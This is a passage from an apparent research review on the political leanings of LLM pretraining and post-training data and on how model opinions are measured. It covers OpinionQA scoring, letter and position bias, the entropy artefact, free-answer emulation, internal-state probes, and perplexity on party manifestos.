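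Machine translation produced some of the text. Google's patent archive, the website with the most text in C4, uses it for patents that have no English version. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in a language other than English.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Better information about who wrote the training text would not show which views they expressed. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political content of the text directly. They drew random samples from four pretraining corpora and one post-training dataset, and used all of a second post-training dataset. They excluded non-English documents and, when sampling, sections devoted to code or mathematics.

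Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covered both centrist and non-political text. If only one model labelled a document left or right, the document received that label. If one model labelled it left and the other right, it received Gemma's label.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
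| Dolmino3 | Final part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 SFT set | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 DPO set | Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, about 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned politically left or right, compared with 2.46% of the post-training documents. The political documents in the post-training data leaned further left than those in the pretraining data.

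The balance of views varies widely between issues, which the overall ratios don't show. Ceron and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to classify documents as supporting or opposing eight broad policies. Among the Pile documents that took a side, 77% supported more environmental protection and 75% supported a "liberal society", which includes minority rights and gender equality. Only 27% supported free-market policies. The documents were more evenly split on restricting migration (46% in favour) and on tougher law and order (42%). Since a poll question concerns one issue, these shares are more useful than the overall ratio for testing the mirror hypothesis.

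*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 politically sensitive topics in C4. Language models annotated the documents from the viewpoints of several personas, and the researchers used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is negligible. Text on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion leaned strongly left, in line with the results for the Pile.

Text on economic topics was fairly balanced, but Ceron and colleagues found that documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered those supporting them by almost three to one in both the Pile and RefinedWeb. RefinedWeb and C4 both come from Common Crawl, so different sources probably don't fully explain the disagreement. The two studies covered different topics and used different annotation methods, and they may have differed in what counted as an economic view. The leftward lean on social issues is better established than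 the lean on economics.

### How reliable are the ratios?

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,923 US news articles that people had already labelled. When it classified an article as left-leaning, it was right 83% of the time (precision), but it found only 59% of the left-leaning articles (recall). For right-leaning articles, precision was 80% and recall was 75%. On a smaller set of documents from Dolma, recall was again lower for left-leaning documents (81%) than for right-leaning ones (89%).

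This suggests that the ratios understate the lean to the left. Correcting for the errors on news articles, by multiplying each count by its precision and dividing by its recall, raises Dolma3's ratio from 1.77 to about 2.3.

The correction assumes, though, that a training corpus resembles the test articles, and Dolma3 contains far more neutral text. Neutral articles made up 39% of the test set, but the classifier labelled about 94% of Dolma3 neutral. If it wrongly labelled 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, these mistakes would account for about a quarter of all the left-leaning documents it reported in Dolma3. Ceron and colleagues chose a classifier that would miss few political documents, accepting more false alarms, and neither test measured how often it raises false alarms on ordinary web pages. The true ratio could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

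The definition of "left" is also American, since the classifier's instructions equate left with Democratic viewpoints and right with Republican ones. They list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the legal name. Under these instructions, a British Conservative's defence of the National Health Service could well count as left-leaning. Instructions based on another country's parties would give different ratios for the same text.

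Using language models as judges creates a further problem, because their own political leanings may affect the labels. A model that treated progressive language as ordinary would tend to label it neutral, which would fit the low recall for left-leaning articles. Human judgment doesn't settle every case either. Two people who labelled documents for Ceron and colleagues agreed closely on environmental policy, with a kappa of 0.89, but much less on financial policy, at 0.48. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning complete agreement.)

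As a check on the classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 major US news outlets, which they had classed as left- or right-leaning using human labels of the outlets' articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of these documents in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma3 and 79.9% in Dolmino3. This is weak confirmation of the classifier's results, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) counted as left-leaning, so taking the same number of documents from each outlet would have produced nearly the same result. The count also included only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

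Even if the ratios are accurate, they are based on numbers of documents, not authors or words. Of the Dolma3 documents that lean left or right, 64% lean left, but the share of their authors who lean left could be quite different, as with the posts about the bypass.

### State media in the corpus

Text is easier to count by publisher than by viewpoint, because a web address often identifies the publisher. Li and colleagues took a database of state media outlets, found the outlets' websites and searched for their pages in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. They found articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. The outlets range from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled ones such as Russia's RT.

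State media made up only 0.36% of English pages in the 2013 crawls, about 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% by 2025. But the share of these pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute a first jump in this share, in 2016, to a doubling of pages from controlled outlets, and a second, in late 2024, to publishers opting out of web crawlers. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed far less. The share of government-controlled news in a corpus can therefore grow even if governments publish no more of it.

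The exact percentages depend on how the database classifies each outlet. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classifications to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. With the 2022 classifications, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. In 2025, the database reclassified the agency that runs Voice of America, which changed the American pages from entirely independent to 58% controlled.

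State media supply a much larger share of the pages in languages with little web text, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Controlled outlets account for about 60% of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian, and for over 95% of those in Latin-script Serbian. State media also supply 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, all from independent broadcasters. The percentages cover only outlets in the database, so they leave out government messages on other websites.

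## Surveying a model with multiple-choice polls

Comparing a corpus with a model also requires a measure of the model's opinions. The standard method comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who collected Pew survey questions into a dataset called OpinionQA. The base models they tested resembled some groups of Americans more than others, and they suggested this might be because of who wrote the training text. A later study proposed a simpler explanation that does not involve the writers.

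### How OpinionQA scores a model

The 1,498 questions come from 15 polls that Pew conducted between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, privacy, family life and trust in science. About 2,500 to 10,200 people answered each poll. Because Pew records its respondents' age, income, religion and party, Santurkar and colleagues could work out how the US public as a whole and 60 groups within it answered each question.

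They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, ranging from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Four were base models: OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The developers published little about the training, so j1-grande may have had some fine-tuning. Each prompt contained one question and its lettered options in Pew's order, without saying who was answering. The researchers calculated the opinion distributions from the rescaled probabilities of the letters, leaving out the option to refuse because it doesn't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

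They used the Wasserstein distance to compare a model's answers with a group's. If each opinion distribution is pictured as a row of piles of earth, with one pile per option and neighbouring options one step apart, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other. Moving all the earth by one step counts as 1.

Suppose 40% of a group answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all", while a model gives each option 25%. The cheapest way to turn the model's answers into the group's is to move 15 percentage points from "not at all" to "a great deal", which is three steps and costs 0.45, and 5 points from "not too much" to "a fair amount", which costs 0.05. The distance is therefore 0.5. With N options it can be at most N − 1, which is 3 here, so the score for this question is

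1 − WD/(N − 1) = 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83

The model's score for a group is the average over all the questions. A score of 1 means that the two always answer identically, and 0 means that they are always at opposite ends of the scale. This distance is useful because it takes account of how far apart two answers are. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" loses a third as much of its score as one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues placed the last option in the middle of the scale when it was an answer such as "neither" or "about the same".

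### Which groups the base models resembled

These are some of the scores for the larger base model from each developer:

| Group | davinci (OpenAI) | j1-jumbo (AI21) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.828 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.797 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.828 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.794 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.797 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.814 |
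| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.785 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| Roman Catholic | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.774 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.818 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.792 |

All four base models showed much the same pattern. Santurkar and colleagues described them as closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. People who said their religion was "nothing in particular" scored as high as these two religious groups, and slightly higher than Protestants in all four models. People over 65, widowed people and those who attend religious services very often had low scores. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any of the nine models was.

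The differences between groups are small. Davinci's scores for the lowest and highest incomes are 0.024 apart, which on a yes/no question would be an average of 2.4 percentage points. Two base models can differ by more than that on the same group. For the lowest incomes, ada scored 0.833 and davinci 0.801. Still, the groups ranked in nearly the same order across four models from two developers, which is why Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from similar pools of writers.

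That idea doesn't fit well with what researchers know about those writers. People who had not finished high school were among the best matches for every base model, but they probably write little of the news, Wikipedia articles and Reddit-linked pages that developers favour. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and found that it gave higher scores to newspapers from richer and better-educated areas. The political results are also puzzling. Three of the four base models were closer to conservatives than to liberals, and davinci was equally close to both, but Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they sampled. This evidence isn't decisive, because nobody has counted the authors or views in these four models' corpora, but it is a reason to look for another cause.

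### A preference for the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested the polling method itself in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, using factual questions. They gave 43 models, with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions covered topics such as a person's sex, health insurance and income. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

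These questions vary in how evenly they divide Americans. About half of respondents are female, but almost everyone answers "no" when asked whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. A model that had learned anything about the population should be much more certain about the second question, but each base model spread its answers about as evenly on that question as on the first. The spread depended mainly on model size, with larger models giving more even answers to every question.

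The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the letters instead of the answers. They presented each question with its answers in different orders while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that each answer appeared as option A. They defined a model's "A-bias" as the average probability it gave to A, minus the share A would get in an even split. On a yes/no question, a model that gives A an average of 80% has an A-bias of 0.3. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models.

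The paper illustrates the problem with the question about giving birth. When A is "yes" and B is "no", the model in the example gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. When the answers are swapped, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After rescaling so that the two probabilities add up to 1, the probability of "yes" is 88% in the first version and 16% in the second. A researcher who used only the first version would conclude that the model represents a population in which most people have recently given birth.

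People also tend to favour the first options they read. To find out whether models do the same, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the letters separately from the positions, so that A might label the last option. They found that the letter influenced answers more than the position did, particularly in small models. They guessed that A benefits from being a common first word in English sentences, and tested this by replacing the label B with I, which is an even more common first word. Small models then favoured I. Using labels such as R, S and N somewhat weakened the preference for particular letters but strengthened the preference for particular positions.

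The result with the letter I suggests that these models were matching how often the word "I" starts a sentence in their corpus, as their training encourages, rather than how often an opinion appears there. A model can therefore follow its training text closely and still give poll answers that contain no information about the views in that text.

Newer models still have this problem. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put OpinionQA questions to three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. They numbered the options instead of lettering them and recorded the option with the highest score. All three models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Liu and colleagues concluded that these answers could not count as value preferences and left them out of their analysis of the effects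 of fine-tuning.

A figure of 94.9% means that the content of the options almost never changed the choice. The preference may still have been weak, because a model that gives the first of four options a probability of 30%, and each of the others just over 23%, will choose the first every time.

Some fine-tuned models are also very sensitive to the order of the answer options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested versions of Phi-3-mini, a small chat model, and found that reversing the answer scale changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of a step on a five-point scale.

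*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models have much less position bias on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and that asking a model to think step by step reduces the bias further. These results may not carry over to opinion polls, because a poll question has no correct answer to lead a model to the same option wherever it appears. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, treats reordering the options as the only workable remedy for position bias when a company's service returns only the text of the answer.

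### Nearly even answers when the order is random

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used reordering to correct for the bias. They averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, or over a large sample when there were too many. In the example about giving birth, averaging 88% and 16% gives 52% "yes".

After the correction, the base models' answers were close to evenly split on every question, with almost the highest possible entropy. The correction also removed the differences between small and large models, so those differences had come from the models' preferences for letters and positions. The researchers tried eight other prompts, including one laid out as an interview and one that asked the model to answer as a member of a US household, and got very similar results.

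They also repeated the test on the OpinionQA questions. Every model they tested gave answers that were closer to an even split than to the answers of any demographic group. They left out OpenAI's models because of cost, so they did not retest davinci or ada on the Pew questions. Davinci's answers to the census questions were as even as those of the other base models.

One of Santurkar and colleagues' own results fits this finding. Only 1.5% of Pew's respondents refused to answer a typical question, but for the four base models the share was between 13% and 21%. If a model spread its answers evenly over five options, including a refusal, the share would be 20%.

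An even split does not refute the mirror hypothesis. A question followed by lettered options and the word "Answer" looks like an exam question, and the correct answers to exam questions are spread fairly evenly over the letters. A model that can't connect the letters with the content of the options would therefore predict best by dividing its probability fairly evenly among the letters. It might still have learned the balance of opinion in its corpus, but this kind of prompt would not reveal it.

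Fine-tuned models spread their answers less evenly across the options, and the evenness varied more from question to question, as it does among people. But this did not consistently bring their answers closer to the census, except perhaps in the largest models. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

### How an undecided model seems to resemble a group

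Even if base models barely distinguish between the options, they resemble some groups more than others because an even split is closer to the answers of a divided group than to those of a united one.

On a yes/no question, the Wasserstein distance is simply the difference between the two shares of "yes". A model that splits 50/50 therefore scores 0.95 against a group that splits 55/45, and 0.70 against a group that splits 80/20. If the second group changed its mind completely and split 20/80, the model would still score 0.70. Its score depends on how divided the group is, and not at all on which side the group takes. A model with an opinion of its own behaves differently:

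| Share of the group answering "yes" | Score of a model that is 50% "yes" | Score of a model that is 70% "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The score of the model that leans toward "yes" falls by 0.40 when the group changes sides, while the undecided model's score does not fall. A researcher could use this as a check by reversing a group's answers and seeing whether the score falls.

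Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the pattern this arithmetic predicts. When they compared models with the populations of the 50 US states, each model seemed closest to the states whose answers had the highest entropy. The same was true of the groups in the Pew polls and of national populations in two international surveys. Entropy is only an approximate guide to the score when the options form a scale. On a four-point scale, a group split equally between the two ends has the same entropy as one split equally between the first two options. But a model that gives all four options equal probability would score 0.83 against the first group and 0.67 against the second.

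This accounts for the groups that stood out in OpinionQA. The answers closest to an even split come from people on low incomes among the income groups, moderates among the ideology groups, and Protestants and Catholics among the religion groups. People over 65 and widowed people are the furthest from an even split among the age and marital status groups. A model that splits its answers evenly would therefore produce the same pattern whoever had written its training text. This would also explain why four models from two companies agreed so well and, if people who had not finished high school were also more evenly divided than postgraduates, why they could be a better match.

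Base models favour A when the options appear in a fixed order, so they are not exactly undecided. But a mild preference for A makes little difference to their average score over many questions. Suppose a group always splits 80/20, and the majority's answer is A on half of the questions and B on the other half. A model that always gives A 60% scores 0.80 on the first half and 0.60 on the second, for an average of 0.70, the same as an undecided model. Against a group that splits 55/45, the model that gives A 60% would average 0.90, so the more divided group would still appear to be the better match. If the model always gave A 90%, it would average 0.60 against both groups. In practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that most models' scores followed the groups' entropy even before correcting for option order.

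The artefact may also have affected two other results in OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues asked the models 500 of the more contentious questions and told them which group to imitate. This usually improved the scores but did not remove the differences between groups. Davinci scored 0.873 when imitating people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.841 when imitating people with incomes of $100,000 or more. If its answers stayed spread fairly evenly across the options whichever group it was imitating, it would always score higher with the more divided group.

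They also found that the models were inconsistent across topics. The group that davinci matched best overall was its best match on only 56% of individual topics. They took such low figures as a sign that models express "a patchwork of disparate opinions". But an undecided model would also appear inconsistent, because it would best match the most divided group, and that group varies by topic.

### What the criticism does not settle

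To check whether the order of the options mattered, Santurkar and colleagues reran their analysis with each question's options in random order. Davinci's score was 0.811 for incomes under $30,000 and 0.790 for incomes of $100,000 or more, and the ranking of groups was largely the same. They also tried adding instructions to the prompt, with and without an example of the answer format. On the 500 contentious questions, an instruction raised davinci's score for people over 65 from 0.771 to 0.819, an increase twice as large as the original difference between the scores for the lowest and highest incomes. But people over 65 still had the lowest score of any age group.

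These checks are good evidence that the order of Pew's options did not produce the ranking of groups. They don't rule out the entropy artefact, because an undecided model would give the same answers, and so produce the same ranking, whatever the order of the options.

It is less certain how much of the original ranking the artefact explains. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that the scores rise with a group's entropy, but they did not calculate how much of the difference between, say, the lowest and highest income groups would remain after accounting for entropy. In one version of their paper, they write only that the effect "partially explains" some of the earlier findings.

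The case is weaker for some chat models. Before the correction for order, Llama 2 70B Chat and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct did not follow the trend on the Pew questions. These three models used the most computing power in pretraining of any in the comparison. Perhaps they had real leanings that brought them closer to some groups than to others. That would matter for OpinionQA's fine-tuned models, some of which resembled different groups than the base models did.

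After the correction, however, these three followed the same trend as the rest. A leaning based on the content of the answers should remain when their order changes, so this suggests that order produced most of the exception. A strong preference for one letter or position could have caused it, just as giving A 90% removed the difference between the two groups above. But fine-tuned models' corrected answers still varied from question to question, so the content still had some effect.

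A more basic reply is that a failed measurement does not show that there was nothing to measure. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found direct evidence that the probabilities of the answer letters can be misleading. (Hashimoto was also an author of the OpinionQA study.) They told models a biased coin's exact probability of landing heads and asked for a simulated flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails were far from the figure in the prompt. The models did much better when they wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

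Meister and colleagues then asked five fine-tuned models to predict the answers of particular groups to opinion questions and to questions about which books they would read. They measured the error as total variation distance, for which 0 is a perfect match:

| How the model gave its answer | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| A sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
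| Percentages stated in writing | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Even split, for comparison | 0.363 | 0.363 |

The models' letter probabilities predicted these groups' answers less accurately than an even split would have, but the percentages they wrote were considerably more accurate than an even split. The letter probabilities were inaccurate because the models put nearly all their probability on one or two options, the opposite of what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in base models. The experiment did not include any base models, so it doesn't show that base models have opinions that their letter probabilities don't reveal. Predicting how Republicans answer a question is also different from giving a Republican answer when the prompt doesn't specify a group.

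The percentages a model states for the answers to a poll question often don't match the answer letter it is most likely to choose. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two in three fine-tuned models, using questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. When a model was asked to answer as a typical person from a given country, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the most probable letter on 37% of questions. A model can therefore describe a country's opinions fairly well and still choose an option to which it gave a lower percentage.

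The entropy artefact also affects stated percentages. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia ranked second out of 66 countries in similarity to the model's answers, although the developers had trained the model on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options, and so were the model's percentages, which were on average more even than real countries' answers. Combining the percentages with the letter probabilities made the model's answers less even, and Mongolia fell to tenth place.

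## Measuring opinions through free answers, text probabilities and internal states

Base models spread their answers to multiple-choice polls almost evenly across the options once researchers correct for option order. If the lettered format causes this, the models should do better when they can answer in their own words.

### Emulating people and estimating percentages

Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish two ways of predicting poll results with a language model. In emulation, the model answers as one person at a time, and the researcher adds up many of these answers. In estimation, the model directly estimates what percentage of people would choose each option.

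Emulation is more relevant to the mirror hypothesis because it depends on which people the model imitates when it continues a text. Estimation is a factual task that a model might do well after training on a few articles that report poll results.

The researchers ran both tasks on 59 Pew questions about economic inequality, each with four options. They used base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B. They compared the results with the answers of the US public and of six groups within it: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

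For emulation, each base model continued an interview transcript. To make the participant a Democrat, the researchers added an earlier exchange in which the participant said so. They instructed the post-trained models to answer as a person with that attribute. None of the models saw Pew's answer options. Each model answered every question 100 times, and a language model matched the answers to the options.

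The judge could match between 79% and 87% of each base model's answers. On a sample of 200 answers, it agreed with a member of the research team 74% of the time (kappa 0.66), so some of the error in the emulation scores probably comes from the judge.

These are the average errors for the public and the six groups, with 0 as a perfect match:

| Model | Emulation: total variation | Emulation: Wasserstein | Estimation: total variation | Estimation: Wasserstein |
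|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| OLMo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| OLMo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
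| Even split | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In emulation, every base model was closer to the human answers than its post-trained version, on both measures, for the public and for each group. The post-trained models tended to repeat themselves. Two-word phrases overlapped 8 to 14 times as much between their answers as between the base models' answers, even though the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 to get more variety.

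The prompt for the general public may have put the post-trained models at a disadvantage. It called for responses reflecting "the full range of American opinion" but also for a single participant's answer, and no single answer can do both. The prompts for the six groups did not have this problem, and the base models were still more accurate.

In estimation, the post-trained versions of the two larger models were more accurate than the base versions, and the two 7B models were about equally accurate. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest error. A researcher who only needs percentages would therefore get more accurate ones by asking a capable assistant than by adding up free answers from any of these base models.

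### Whether the free answers beat guessing

An even split is the obvious standard for a base model, given how such models behave in multiple-choice polls. Each of the three base models was compared with the public and each of the six groups, making 21 comparisons. The free answers were more accurate than an even split in 20 of them by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation distance.

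The measures give different results because total variation distance ignores how far apart two options are. Suppose 40% of a group think a problem is very serious, 35% somewhat serious, 15% not very serious and 10% not serious at all. A model's answers split 10%, 65%, 15% and 10%, so 30% of them have shifted one step, from "very serious" to "somewhat serious". The model's total variation distance from the group is therefore 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 of an even split. Its Wasserstein distance, which takes the size of the shift into account, is also 0.30, but that is far better than the even split's 0.55.

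Free answers may be especially prone to this kind of error. Someone who tells an interviewer that inequality is a problem hasn't said whether it is a very big one. The researchers told the judge not to infer a stronger answer than the one given.

By total variation distance, all three base models were more accurate than an even split for Democrats and very liberal people, and less accurate for Republicans and very conservative people. Much of this apparent left-leaning bias comes from using an even split as the standard. An even split has an error of 0.343 for very liberal people but only 0.235 for very conservative people, whose answers to these questions were more evenly spread. The base models' errors differed much less between the two groups, at 0.253 to 0.281 for very liberal people and 0.270 to 0.284 for very conservative people.

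These figures are also evidence that the models were not just spreading their free answers evenly. If they had been, their errors would have been much lower for very conservative people than for very liberal people, but the errors for very conservative people were slightly higher.

Qwen3 14B allows a more direct comparison. When Grief-Albert and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters, the base model was about as inaccurate as an even split. With free answers, its Wasserstein error was about a fifth lower than an even split's. Letter probabilities were not always this inaccurate, and the 8B base model did best with them.

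### Differences between groups

If a base model has learned something about who holds which opinions, its answers should change when the interview participant changes. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of the six groups, both in the Pew answers and in each model's answers. The rank correlation between the two sets of 15 distances was between 0.61 and 0.75 for the base models and between 0.35 and 0.59 for the post-trained models.

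The base models understated the differences between groups, shrinking them to about 70% of their real size on average, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. At these ratios, if Democrats and Republicans were really 20 percentage points apart on a yes/no question, the gap would be 14 points in a base model and 40 in a post-trained one. Grief-Albert and colleagues see the exaggeration as a sign that post-trained models play stereotypes.

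The correlations are good evidence that the base models distinguish between groups, but they are a fairly easy test. Four of the six groups are political, so a model that had learned only that the left and right disagree about economics would do quite well. The distances also don't show which side a group takes, so a model that swapped the opinions of the left-wing and right-wing groups could still get a high correlation. However, the base models' low Wasserstein errors make such a swap unlikely.

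The 70% figure may be too high because small samples differ by chance. Two sets of 80 answers drawn at random from the same even four-way split would have a total variation distance of about 0.1. This noise adds more to the distances between groups in the models' answers than to those in Pew's much larger samples.

The evidence is weaker when the interview does not mention a group, which is the case closest to the mirror hypothesis. The base models' total variation distance from the US public was 0.236 to 0.253, compared with 0.251 for an even split. Their Wasserstein distance was clearly smaller than an even split's, at 0.386 to 0.398 compared with 0.547. So the models put their answers in roughly the right part of the scale, but did not reproduce the exact percentages.

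Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, tested whether models stay in character when the character has a disagreeable opinion. They had base and post-trained versions of six models finish statements by speakers such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats. A third of the prompts expressed dislike, and about a third of the base models' completions included something negative about the other group. Only 9% of the post-trained models' completions did, even though the prompt for these models included instructions not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant.

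The base models' completions agreed with the opinion in the prompt nearly 80% of the time, about 20 percentage points more than the post-trained models' completions did. But since the prompt stated the opinion, the experiment shows only that base models can continue a text in line with it, not that they have learned how common the opinion is.

Free answers are also less sensitive to the layout of the options. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten post-trained models, using over 30 million simulated answers to US and German questions. The study reversed the options and presented them with or without letters. In the largest models, agreement between these versions (again measured by kappa) was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.76 when a model answered freely and then classified its own answer. Asking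 for percentages gave the closest match to the opinion distributions of human groups, which fits the estimation results. The study did not include base models.

### Reading opinions from a model's internal state

When a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. The final step, called the unembedding, turns the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token. Some researchers skip that step and use a probe, a small statistical model that predicts something directly from the internal numbers. In opinion research, the prompt names a group and asks a survey question, and the probe predicts how that group answered. Researchers fit the probe to real survey answers, leaving the language model unchanged, then test it on answers they held back.

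Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026), in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, used probes to study what models had learned about 22 demographic groups. The probes' predictions were 52% to 66% closer to the human answers than the models' own outputs were. The probes were competitive with fine-tuning the models on survey data and used nearly a 300th of the computation.

Jahanparast and colleagues found the information about opinions in the middle layers and concluded that the unembedding kept it from reaching the output. According to Paper Notes' summary, *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, they retrained only the unembedding of one model and closed most of the gap. They also found internal features that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the model's answers closer to or further from those groups' opinions.

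A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the model's internal state, but not that the model uses the information when it answers. Testing this requires an intervention, such as changing the features. A probe also has an advantage over the model's output because it has learned from real survey answers. For instance, it may have learned that few people choose the most extreme option, which would improve its predictions even if the language model contained no information about the group.

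In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) found evidence that this is a serious problem in the base model Mistral 7B. The study covered 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. A probe predicted the groups' survey answers from 128 numbers in a single attention head, one of the model's 1,024 components that carry information between tokens. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's answer-letter probabilities were.

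But Robbani got a still lower error without using the language model, by predicting that each group would answer a question as the other groups did on average. For groups defined by age and party, this gave a Wasserstein error of 0.133, compared with 0.211 for a probe. The probes barely predicted which groups were more in favour on a given question. For the single head, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the groups was between −0.05 and 0.07, while the highest the survey data allowed was about 0.8. The model's own answers did no worse, at 0.06 to 0.11. So the probes had improved mainly at predicting how people in general answer each question.

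Robbani did find information about groups after averaging over hundreds of questions. Groups with similar opinions tended to have similar internal representations, with correlations of up to 0.63 after correcting for the search for the best head. Part of this similarity came from the wording of the prompts, since the names of similar groups often contain similar words. In one head that Robbani examined in detail, five of the six combinations of traits still showed correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 after allowing for wording, but the evidence was weak for race combined with religion. The network therefore represents roughly which groups resemble each other overall, even though a probe cannot recover what each group thinks about a particular issue.

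Replacing the whole group description in the prompt changed Mistral's answers by only 0.004 on average, about 1% of the model's total error of 0.37. This seems to contradict the finding that base models show 70% of the real differences between groups. However, Robbani used the probabilities of the answer letters, which often carry little information in base models, while Grief-Albert and colleagues used free text, newer models and broader groups. Testing one model on the same questions with both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from using letter probabilities.

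Even a perfect probe of this kind would be only indirect evidence for the mirror hypothesis. Its prompts name a group, so, like estimation, it measures what a model has learned about that group's opinions rather than the opinions the model gives by default.

### Predicting the words of political parties

Researchers can also avoid survey questions by measuring how well a model predicts political text. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) did this with manifestos, debates in national parliaments and speeches from the European Parliament, in 37 languages. They tested base and post-trained versions of five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families.

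The main measure was perplexity, which expresses the pretraining loss as a number of choices. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. If a base model was trained on more text like one party's than another's, its perplexity should be lower on the first party's text.

Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties by how well each model predicted their manifestos in ten languages. The most predictable family in a language received 4 points and the least predictable 0. These are the averages for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B:

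| Party family | Average points |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4 |
| Socialist and other left | 2.1 |
| Liberal | 1.8 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 |

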